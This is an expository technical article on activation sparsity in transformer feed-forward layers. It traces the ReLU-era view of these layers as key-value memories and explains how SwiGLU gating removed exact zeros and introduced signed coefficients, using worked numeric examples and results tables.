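# Activation sparsity and signed activations in gated feed-forward layers

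## Feed-forward layers as memories in the ReLU years (2017 to 2022)

Activation sparsity is the tendency of a neural network's hidden values to be mostly zero or close to zero on any one input, with different values standing out on different inputs. In language models, the topic mainly concerns the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a typical transformer (the architecture behind nearly all of these models). Sparsity can reduce computation because a computer can skip multiplications by zero. It also helps with interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do, because a layer is easier to analyze when only a few of its parts are active on a given word.

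Around 2020, researchers began to study the feed-forward layer as a kind of memory, in which each hidden unit responds to a pattern in the text by adding a stored vector to the model's running state. The evidence came from layers that use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Nearly all current language models instead use gated layers such as SwiGLU, whose hidden values can be positive or negative and are almost never exactly zero, so it is unclear how much of the memory description applies to them.

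### The transformer layer, unit by unit

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which a stack of layers updates. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

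Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. This is called a residual connection. One vector per token runs through the model from bottom to top, and every part takes its input from that vector and adds its output back. The name for this vector, the residual stream, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At the top of a language model, a final matrix, the output embedding, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

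The original feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a ReLU between them:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the layer's input, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and max(0, z) is ReLU(z). In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, x had 512 entries and the hidden vector had 2,048. Each entry of the hidden vector is called a unit, or neuron.

The same formula comes apart into a sum with one term per unit. Take column i of W₁ and call it the unit's key, kᵢ. Take row i of W₂ and call it the unit's value vector, vᵢ. Leaving out the offsets,

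FFN(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x)

The number mᵢ is the unit's coefficient. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as the key kᵢ and negative when it points away. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ stay fixed after training, so the unit can only add a multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream, with a coefficient that varies from token to token.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the input is x = (2, 1), and the layer has three units.

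| Unit | Key | Key · x | Coefficient | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

Only the first key matches. The layer outputs (2, 4), and the residual stream becomes (2, 1) + (2, 4) = (4, 5). (Real models also rescale the vector around each layer, which this example ignores.) Deleting units 2 and 3 would not change the result for this token. The size of their negative dot products doesn't matter either, since ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into zero. For a different token with x = (−1, 1), the dot products are −1, 2 and 0, so only unit 2 fires and the layer adds (6, 0).

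### From formula to memory

This sum resembles attention, which compares a query vector with a set of keys, one for each token in the context, and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Vaswani and colleagues with pointing out that the feed-forward layer can be described the same way. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) showed that replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the offsets turns the feed-forward formula into attention over a fixed list of learned keys and values, which is the same for every context. They then built a model that had extra learned key-value pairs inside attention instead of feed-forward layers, and it performed competitively with ordinary transformers on standard language-modeling tests.

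That result shows that a store of key-value pairs can replace a feed-forward layer, but not what an ordinary feed-forward layer has stored. The formulas also differ in an important way. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a strong match for one key lowers the weight on all the others. ReLU coefficients have no fixed sum, so ten units or two thousand can fire, each at any strength, and the formula does not favor either case.

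In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what feed-forward layers store. They studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 1,024 dimensions, and each feed-forward layer had 4,096 units, for a total of 65,536. They conjectured that each key detects a particular pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value vector represents the tokens likely to come next.

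To test the claim about keys, they drew 10 units at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each unit, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence, where a prefix is the sentence up to some token. They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients to a graduate student in language processing. The student had to find patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, describe them, and label each one "shallow" (such as a repeated word or phrase) or "semantic" (such as a shared topic).

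The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A unit in layer 1 responded most to text ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows that had no wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

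A second experiment, which needed no human judgment, supported the same conclusion. Geva and colleagues took 100 units per layer and deleted the first, the last or a random token from each unit's top 50 prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the unit's coefficient more than deleting the first. The effect of deleting the last token was smaller in the upper layers, as would be expected if units there respond more to topic than to the latest word.

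The annotation is good evidence that a unit's strongest activations have something in common, but much weaker evidence about its other activations. The students read only 25 texts per unit, while the activity figures below imply that the average unit in this model fired on at least a tenth of all prefixes, which means millions of texts in a corpus of this size. The study also did not compare the units with random directions in the same space, whose top 25 texts might also look alike to a motivated reader. The average of 3.6 patterns per unit does not quite fit the picture of one slot holding one thing, although many of the patterns overlapped (one unit had both "ends with the word 'press'" and "about the press or news").

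### What the value vectors predicted

Testing the other half of the conjecture required reading a value vector as a prediction. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding and applied softmax, as though the value vector were the final state of the residual stream. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities themselves are not calibrated, because in use the layer first multiplies the vector by a coefficient that changes from token to token. The ranking of tokens is more stable, and Geva and colleagues relied on the fact that the coefficient does not alter it. (That holds for positive coefficients. A negative one would turn the ranking upside down.)

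"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" also applies a strict test to every unit in the model. The test takes the prefix that activates the unit most and checks whether the token that came next in the training text is the top-ranked token of the unit's value vector. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%.

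The 3.5% success rate is several thousand times better than chance, since guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would succeed 0.0004% of the time, and the units were not trained to pass this test. But more than 96% of units failed it even in the best layer. The test is harsh because it uses one prefix and one token, when several continuations may be reasonable. A more lenient measure, the rank of the true next token under the value vector, also improved toward the top of the model.

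The clearest cases were among the value vectors that put the most probability on their top token. Geva and colleagues picked the top 100 of these, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the unit's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted token. The match rate varied widely. One layer-15 unit had "part" as its top token, and 92% of its top 50 prefixes continued with that word, while a layer-12 unit for "jail" had a match rate of 4%.

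Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may represent information in a different set of directions from the output embedding, which would make that matrix unsuitable for interpreting their values. This is plausible, but it means that the second half of the memory interpretation, that each value holds the continuation of its key's pattern, had direct support only in the top six layers of one model.

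### How many units were active

Geva and colleagues counted the units with nonzero coefficients on 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text. Depending on the layer, 10% to 50% of the 4,096 units were active, or about 410 to 2,050. They describe this as "hundreds" of active memories, which is far more than the few matching keys that a memory lookup suggests. The share was lowest around layer 10, where semantic patterns also began to outnumber shallow ones.

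In the model used to popularize the interpretation of feed-forward layers as memories, a typical token activated hundreds of units in every layer, and as many as half the units in some layers, so it was never literally true that only a few keys matched.

At every layer, in at least 68% of examples, the top-ranked token of the layer's summed output was not the top-ranked token of any of its units. When at least one unit did agree with the layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues proposed that individual units may cache very common patterns, while other predictions require combining the outputs of several units.

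Adding the layer's output to the residual stream blended the predictions further. In the great majority of examples, the residual stream's top token stayed the same after a feed-forward layer. When it changed, it rarely became the layer's own top token. More often it became a third token, a compromise between the two. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a layer may work partly by lowering the probability of the current top token so that another takes its place. About a third of the model's final predictions were already in place in the bottom few layers.

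The key-value reading still holds, since the algebra is exact for any number of active units. But with 400 active slots, a correct label on one of them explains only a small part of what the layer did.

### Exact sparsity in trained ReLU models

Other ReLU transformers activated a far smaller share of their units. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) counted active units in T5, Google's family of text-to-text models. They used ReLU versions that they had fine-tuned on classification and reading-comprehension tasks. In T5-Large, with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the units. In the 3-billion-parameter T5-XLarge, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3%.

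Zhang and colleagues compared these figures with the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues had found, and suggested a possible reason for the difference in a footnote. A network with random weights has about half its units active, because a random key is as likely to give a negative dot product as a positive one. They guessed that a model that stays near that level after training on a smaller dataset may not be making full use of its parameters. The two models also differed in architecture, training task and size, and nobody varied these one at a time.

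Zhang and colleagues then turned the feed-forward layers of trained models into mixtures of experts (MoE), networks in which a small router chooses a few sub-networks to run for each input. They called this MoEfication. First they sorted the units into groups of 32, putting together units that tended to fire on the same inputs. Then they trained a router to predict which groups would be active and ran only those. With 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters in use, the models kept over 95% of their original performance.

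In T5-Large, accuracy depended heavily on which units ran. When a trained router selected 20% of the units, in groups built from co-activation, accuracy on MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) fell from 89.5% to 87.5%. With random groups and a router that ignored activity, it fell to 36.3%. The active fifth therefore contributed nearly all of the layers' useful output, and its members changed with the input. Some groups were more specialized than others. In the converted T5-Small, some ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%.

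*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of exact sparsity from this period. Li and colleagues trained T5 on web text and found that the share of nonzero coefficients fell during training. In T5-Base it began near 50% and ended at an average of 2.7% across layers, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. A vision transformer (ViT), which classifies images with the same kind of layers, averaged 6.3%. ViT normally uses a smoother activation function called GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count zeros. This change lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

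The last column below converts each percentage to a count by multiplying it by the number of units in a layer, because a person trying to interpret the layer has to deal with that many units.

| Model | Units per layer | Share active | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 language model (Geva and colleagues) | 4,096 | 10% to 50% | 410 to 2,050 |
| T5-Base (Li and colleagues) | 3,072 | 2.7% on average | 83 |
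| ViT-B/16 (Li and colleagues) | 3,072 | 6.3% on average | 190 |
| T5-Large (Zhang and colleagues) | 4,096 | under 5% for 90% of inputs | under 205 |
| T5-XLarge (Zhang and colleagues) | 16,384 | under 3% for 80% of inputs | under 490 |

Dead units, which never fire and could be removed, do not explain the low averages in T5-Base. Li and colleagues tested this on about 410,000 tokens. In the first layer, roughly 93.5% of units fired on fewer than 10% of tokens and a few fired on about half, but none was dead. The other layers looked similar. Nearly every unit was used, but each token activated only a small subset, which changed from token to token.

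Li and colleagues found that larger T5 models were sparser. When they made the model deeper, the share of active units fell, to under 1% in many of the middle layers of a 32-layer version. When they made the feed-forward layers wider, the share also fell, but the number of active units rose. A wider layer can therefore skip a larger fraction of its computation, but it has more active units to interpret on each token.

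Another experiment enforced sparsity by keeping only the k largest coefficients in each layer and setting the rest to zero, during training as well as afterward. T5 models came close to their usual accuracy with k = 64. For a vision model, k = 128 left accuracy on clean images unchanged and, when 80% of the training labels were corrupted, raised it from 25.35% to 30.80%. Running time fell only modestly, by around 10% for the largest T5, because existing chips are built for dense arithmetic.

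### Why trained units fall silent

Li and colleagues ran three controls, all on the vision model, which suggest that structure in the data does not fully explain this sparsity. On that explanation, few detectors respond because each piece of text involves few of the world's patterns. In the first control, they replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones. In the second, they replaced the images with random pixels. In the third, they generated an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the model never saw an example twice and could not memorize anything.

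With random labels or random images, every layer still ended with fewer than 10% of its units active. With endless random data, the middle layers were denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of units active, still far below the starting level of 50%. Real labels, real images and memorization all affected the level of sparsity, but none was necessary for sparsity to appear.

Their own proposal is that sparsity comes from the way training begins. Write pᵢ for a unit's dot product before the ReLU, and suppose it is positive, so that mᵢ = pᵢ. Let the layer's output be the network's output, let y be the target, and let the loss be half the squared distance between the two. The rate at which the loss changes with pᵢ is then

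Σⱼ≠ᵢ mⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ) + mᵢ‖vᵢ‖² − vᵢ · y

At the start of training, the value vectors are random, centered on zero and unrelated to one another or to the target, so the first and last terms average out to zero. Because the middle term is always positive, the loss rises with pᵢ on average, and training pushes pᵢ down. In other words, an untrained unit adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to reduce that noise. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

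The argument works for any target, including a meaningless one, which is consistent with the controls. However, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the value vectors depend on the targets after the first few updates, and the averaging no longer holds. The theorem gives the direction of the first steps but does not explain why T5-Base should settle near 3% rather than near 30%. Li and colleagues offer training dynamics as a speculation that the evidence favors, not as a settled cause.

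In the controls, a network trained on noise also has few active units. A low count therefore does not by itself support the interpretation of feed-forward layers as memories, because it does not show that the units have learned meaningful patterns.

### Exact and approximate sparsity

All the shares so far measure exact sparsity, the share of coefficients that equal zero for a given token. Li and colleagues needed no cutoff because ReLU turns every dot product at or below zero into a true zero. The same count would find almost no zeros with GELU, which gives small but nonzero outputs for negative inputs. Yet they showed on the language model BERT that the dot products drift toward negative numbers during training in much the same way with GELU as with ReLU.

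For such models, researchers turned to approximate sparsity, the share of coefficients they could set to zero for a given token with little effect on the model. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as small and what counts as little effect. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of each unit's whole contribution, its coefficient times its value vector, and treated the unit as inactive when that length fell below a threshold. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) defined the limit as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its performance.

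Exact and approximate sparsity are different measurements. Even in ReLU models, approximate sparsity is higher because many coefficients are positive but too small to matter. An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests this. When they penalized the size of coefficients while training a vision model, the share of nonzeros fell from 5.67% to 4.52% with no loss of accuracy. A figure of "70% sparse" for a modern model is therefore not directly comparable to the 97% reported for T5, and only exact sparsity guarantees that skipping the inactive units leaves the output unchanged.

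### What ReLU supplied

The key-value reading drew on four assumptions, which were easy to overlook while every layer under study used ReLU.

1. Silent units contribute nothing. A coefficient of zero removes the value vector entirely, so a list of the active units is a complete account of the layer's output (apart from the fixed offset).
2. Coefficients are never negative. A unit can add its value vector but cannot subtract it, which is why Geva and colleagues could read one ranking of tokens off each value vector.
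3. One key decides the match. A single dot product settles whether the unit fires and how strongly, so the texts with the highest dot products are the natural place to look for its pattern.
4. Few units fire. Nothing in the formula ensures this, and a ReLU layer with random weights has half its units active. It was an observation about trained models, which held well in T5 and poorly in the model that Geva and colleagues studied.

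## How gating removed the zeros and added a sign (2020 to 2023)

The first three of those assumptions follow from the ReLU formula, and they stopped holding for most language models when developers switched to gated layers. A gated unit computes two dot products with its input, instead of one, and multiplies the results. Gating improved predictions for the same number of parameters.

### Gates before the transformer

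Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) for a convolutional language model, which predicts each word from a fixed window of earlier words. Each layer computes two linear functions of its input X and passes one of them through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

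(X ∗ W + b) ⊗ σ(X ∗ V + c)

A sigmoid value near 1 lets the linear half through, and a value near 0 blocks it.

Gated linear units (GLUs) were meant to make deep networks easier to train. During training, gradients, which determine how each weight changes, pass backward through the layers and shrink when they go through many functions that flatten out. The linear half of a GLU lets gradients through without that shrinkage wherever the gate is open. ReLU has a similar path, and Dauphin and colleagues described it as a simplified gate that multiplies its input z by 1 when z is positive and by 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit uses one dot product as both the gate's input and the value being gated, while a GLU computes a separate dot product for each.

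After 100 hours of training for each model on a dataset of almost a billion words, GLU's perplexity was about 5 points lower than ReLU's. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.) Another comparison included a bilinear layer, which omits the sigmoid and multiplies the two linear functions directly. A purely linear network had a perplexity of 115, and the bilinear network reached 61. GLU improved on that by about 20 points, so most of its gain over the linear network came from the multiplication.

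### Shazeer's variants

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the same idea into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried several functions in place of the sigmoid. In the notation of the key-value sum, each unit now has a gate vector gᵢ, an up vector uᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Its gate value is gᵢ · x and its up value is uᵢ · x. The SwiGLU layer is

FFN(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

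SiLU(z) is z times σ(z). Shazeer used its other name, Swish, which is where the "Swi" in "SwiGLU" comes from. ReGLU uses ReLU instead of SiLU, and GEGLU uses GELU.

The additional vector makes each unit 50% larger. Shazeer therefore cut the number of units per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the layers being compared had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of arithmetic (2 × 3,072 = 3 × 2,048). Shazeer trained the base version of T5 for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned it on language-understanding tests, including the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections. In the table, a is the gate value and b is the up value; for the ungated layers, a is the unit's only dot product. Log-perplexity is the loss on held-out text.

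| Layer | Coefficient | Log-perplexity | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(a) | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | GELU(a) | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish | SiLU(a) | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU | σ(a) × b | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | a × b | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(a) × b | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(a) × b | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
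| GEGLU | GELU(a) × b | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

The three ungated layers are within 0.006 of one another in log-perplexity, so a smooth activation function by itself did not help. All five gated layers did better. SwiGLU's log-perplexity is 0.041 lower than ReLU's, which means its perplexity is about 4% lower.

The evidence for using SiLU rather than ReLU inside the gate is much weaker. ReGLU had more than three-quarters of SwiGLU's gain, and the remaining difference was 0.009. Shazeer did each full training run only once, but four shorter runs per layer gave standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010. ReGLU also had the best GLUE average. Based on these results, developers who chose SwiGLU over ReGLU gave up exact zeros for an improvement about as large as the variation between runs.

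Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains, attributing them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and looked for an explanation in how gating affects optimization.

### From option to default

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model released in April 2022, used SwiGLU, according to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023). Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) credits PaLM for the choice. PaLM kept the usual width of four units per dimension of the residual stream, but Meta went back to Shazeer's two-thirds rule, which gives 8/3 units per dimension. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba followed the same rule in its first Qwen models, and gated functions had generally beaten GELU and other baselines in its initial experiments. Google's *Gemma* (2024) used GELU in the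 gate instead of SiLU.

Other developers looked at the same evidence and did not adopt SwiGLU. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) records the tests behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model. SwiGLU averaged 42.95 on a set of language tasks and GELU 42.79. The BLOOM team kept GELU because SwiGLU had run more slowly. They later traced most of the slowdown to a layer width of 5,456, which was a poor fit for the chips, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. The team behind Falcon, a series of open models from Abu Dhabi, also decided against SwiGLU. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no clear gain in accuracy and raises a concern about memory, since a gated layer doubles the number of intermediate values stored during training.

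Later models did not always follow the two-thirds rule strictly. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) points out that the 8/3 ratio is only a suggestion and often gives widths that make layers run slowly. Llama 2 used 2.6875 units per dimension (11,008 per layer) in its 7-billion-parameter version and 3.5 in its 70-billion-parameter version.

SwiGLU was still the most widely adopted gated layer in July 2026, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among its users. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 instead uses squared ReLU without a gate, so it keeps its exact zeros. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared the two functions in a transformer variant with up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower but had lower training loss, and the loss gap grew with scale to 1%.

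### One SwiGLU unit

SiLU is close to ReLU for large inputs of either sign and differs from it most around zero.

| Gate value | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.28 | −3 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU | 2.86 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.0005 |

*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the curve's lowest point is about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. For more negative inputs, the curve rises back toward zero, so a gate value of −5 suppresses the unit more than a gate value of −1 does.

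The up value then multiplies this result, and it can be any positive or negative number. That gives four sign combinations. Here they are with both values at a distance of 3 from zero:

| Gate value | Up value | Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 | adds a large multiple of the value vector |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 | subtracts a large multiple |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 | subtracts a small multiple |
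| −3 | −3 | 0.43 | adds a small multiple |

For the same up value, a gate value of z gives a coefficient eᶻ times as large in magnitude as a gate value of −z, because σ(z)/σ(−z) = eᶻ. This ratio is about 20 at z = 3 and 2.7 at z = 1. Strongly positive and strongly negative gate values therefore give coefficients of very different sizes, while those near zero give coefficients of similar size.

A unit with a negative gate value can also have a large coefficient. The coefficient's magnitude is at most 0.28 times that of the up value, but the up value has no limit. With a gate value of −1.28 and an up value of 10, the coefficient is −2.8, much larger in magnitude than the 0.73 that a unit gets when both values are 1.

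Large coefficients grow faster in a SwiGLU layer than in a ReLU layer. Doubling a ReLU unit's positive dot product doubles its coefficient, while doubling both of the SwiGLU unit's dot products from 3 to 6 raises its coefficient from 8.57 to 35.9, roughly fourfold.

Exact zeros disappear because SiLU is strictly negative for every negative input, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out in its treatment of activation functions. The coefficient is zero only if the gate value or the up value is exactly zero. Each of these conditions holds on a thin sheet through the space of possible inputs, where one dot product vanishes, and an input drawn from any smooth distribution has probability zero of landing on it. ReLU gives zero on an entire half of the space. (Computers have finite precision, so a gate value of −200 does round to a coefficient of zero.)

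How many coefficients are negative? SiLU never changes the sign of its input, so a coefficient is negative exactly when the gate value and the up value have opposite signs. Suppose that the up value is symmetric about zero and independent of the gate value, and let p be the probability that the gate value is positive. Then

P(coefficient < 0) = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

Half of a unit's coefficients are negative regardless of p, the fraction of tokens on which its gate is open, so a unit with p = 5% still subtracts as often as it adds.

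This is an idealization. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the weights of units in 12 gated models and found that gate and up vectors were mostly close to perpendicular, with many exceptions. Even perpendicular vectors don't ensure independent values, because real residual streams are not spread evenly in all directions. A unit's share of negative coefficients can be far from one half. If the up vector equals the gate vector, both values always have the same sign and the coefficient is never negative. If the two vectors are opposite, it is never positive. In one real unit described in *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), the gate value was positive and the up value negative on 67.7% of tokens.

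### The three-unit example again

The earlier example had an input of x = (2, 1) and three ReLU units. To make the units gated, we use their keys as gate vectors, keep their value vectors, and give each unit an up vector.

| Unit | Gate value | SiLU | Up vector | Up value | Coefficient | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.76 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1.76 | (1, 2) | (−1.76, −3.52) |
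| 2 | −1 | −0.27 | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.27 | (3, 0) | (−0.81, 0) |
| 3 | −3 | −0.14 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.14 | (0, −4) | (0, −0.57) |

With ReLU, unit 1 added (2, 4) and the other two units added nothing. Now unit 1 matches as well as before, but its up value is negative, so it subtracts its value vector. Units 2 and 3 also make small contributions. The layer outputs (−2.57, −4.09) instead of (2, 4), and the residual stream becomes (−0.57, −3.09).

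Unit 1 can still add to the output. For the input (2, −1), its gate value is again 2 and its up value is 1, so it contributes (1.76, 3.52).

Deleting units 2 and 3 would now change the output by about a fifth of its length. The example overstates the error because it has only three units and one gate value is near SiLU's minimum, but the error is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

The smooth function removes the zeros, and multiplication by the up value adds the sign. This is why ungated GELU models such as BERT had already lost the zeros. In a ReGLU version of the example, units 2 and 3 would be exactly zero again, and unit 1 would still subtract, with a coefficient of −2.

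### Which sign is positive?

Flip the signs of unit 1's up vector and value vector, to (0, 1) and (−1, −2). For x = (2, 1), the up value becomes 1 and the coefficient becomes 1.76. The contribution is 1.76 × (−1, −2) = (−1.76, −3.52), the same as before. The two minus signs cancel for every input:

SiLU(g · x) × (−u · x) × (−v) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × v

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that this holds for any set of units in any gated layer. Plain layers lack this symmetry because flipping the sign of the input to ReLU, GELU or SiLU does not just flip the sign of the output. For the same reason, flipping the sign of the gate vector changes a SwiGLU layer.

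The sign of a coefficient is therefore a convention. Flipping half the units in a trained model would leave every output unchanged, but it could change the share of negative coefficients in any layer. The contrast within a unit is still real. If a unit has positive coefficients on cooking texts and negative ones on legal texts, flipping it swaps the signs, but the unit still pushes the residual stream in opposite directions on the two kinds of text.

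The size of a coefficient is partly conventional too. Multiplying a unit's up vector by any nonzero number and dividing its value vector by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged, and the sign flip is the case where that number is −1. A unit with a coefficient of 5 may therefore contribute less to the output than a unit with a coefficient of 1. Zhang, Song and colleagues avoid this problem in *ReLU² Wins* by comparing units by the length of their whole contribution. The gate vector can't be rescaled in the same way because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, rescaling SiLU's input does not simply rescale its output.

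### The four assumptions under gating

A SwiGLU layer has no silent units, so a list of the strongly active units now only approximates the layer's output. The error depends on how the small contributions from the other units add up. Suppose that 10,000 units have coefficients of 0.05 or −0.05, with value vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions. Most of their contributions cancel, but the sum still has a length of about 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, as much as one unit with a coefficient of 5. We can't tell from the formula whether the small contributions in a trained model add up this way.

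Coefficients are no longer all positive or zero either, but this assumption can be repaired. Split each coefficient into m⁺, its size when it is positive, and m⁻, its size when it is negative, with the other one set to zero. Then

mv = m⁺v + m⁻(−v)

The unit becomes one gate with two opposite values. When the gate is open, a positive up value selects v and a negative one selects −v. Both amounts are again zero or more, so tokens can be ranked separately for each side, as in the method of Geva and colleagues. A layer of 11,008 units then has 22,016 slots, but they are not independent, because the two slots of a unit share a gate vector, never fire together and hold exact opposites. Each slot also collects leaks, since a coefficient is positive when the gate and up values are both positive or both negative. The algebra works for any weights, so it cannot show that training made both sides meaningful.

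The idea that one key decides the match is now only partly true, because the coefficient depends on two dot products. The coefficient alone does not show which of them was large. A coefficient of 8 can come from a gate value of 8 and an up value of 1, or from a gate value of 3 and an up value of 2.8. The texts with the most extreme coefficients are still a sensible place to look for a unit's pattern, as long as they include both the most positive and the most negative.

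The gate vector and the up vector also play different roles. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, writes the gated layer as a key-value sum and shows that exchanging the two vectors generally changes the output unless the activation function is linear. With SiLU, a gate value of 3 and an up value of −1 give a coefficient of −2.86, while exchanging them gives −0.81. In a bilinear layer, the coefficient would be −3 in either order. Roughly, the gate value determines whether the unit has much effect, and the up value determines the sign of that effect and scales its size.

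Counting nonzero units no longer shows whether few units fire under SwiGLU, because exact sparsity is practically 0% for every token. A more useful test is approximate sparsity, meaning whether a few units account for most of the layer's output. The early-training argument of Li and colleagues partly carries over. Its middle term, mᵢ‖vᵢ‖², now has the same sign as the coefficient, so under the same averaging assumption the first updates tend to shrink coefficients of either sign. But SiLU has no flat region at zero where the coefficients could settle, so the argument predicts small values rather than exact zeros.

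### Does the gate need an unbounded side?

One intuition from ReLU seems to survive all this: the better the input matches the gate vector, the more the unit writes. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need it. They replaced SiLU with a function they call MemGLU:

c × tanh(z) × sech(z)

For positive gate values, the function rises to a peak at 0.88 and then falls back toward zero, so a very strong match has almost no effect. Negative gate values give the same outputs with the sign reversed. The shape comes from the equations of the memristor, an electronic component. Ge and colleagues chose the constant c so that the typical size of the gate's output at the start of training matched SiLU's. With that choice, the peak was about 0.30 in the smaller model and 0.35 in the larger one.

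They trained models with about 9 million and 30 million parameters, using three random seeds for each. Each pair of SwiGLU and MemGLU models had the same initial weights and trained on the same data in the same order.

| Parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 50 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.111% |
| 30 million | 500 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.122% |

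MemGLU was better with all three seeds at the smaller size and worse with all three at the larger one. The gaps are tiny, but two sizes aren't enough to show whether the reversal is the start of a trend. Changing c had more effect than changing the gate. At 9 million parameters, MemGLU with c = 1 beat SwiGLU by 0.523%.

Models trained with SwiGLU nevertheless depended on the unbounded side. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5.0% of gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 54.9% of the sum of squared coefficients. Ge and colleagues altered the gates of the trained models without further training. Holding SiLU at its value at 0.88 for all higher gate values raised the loss by 0.122, and setting it to zero there raised the loss by 0.960. With MemGLU, 4.0% of gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for only 8.6% of the sum of squared coefficients.

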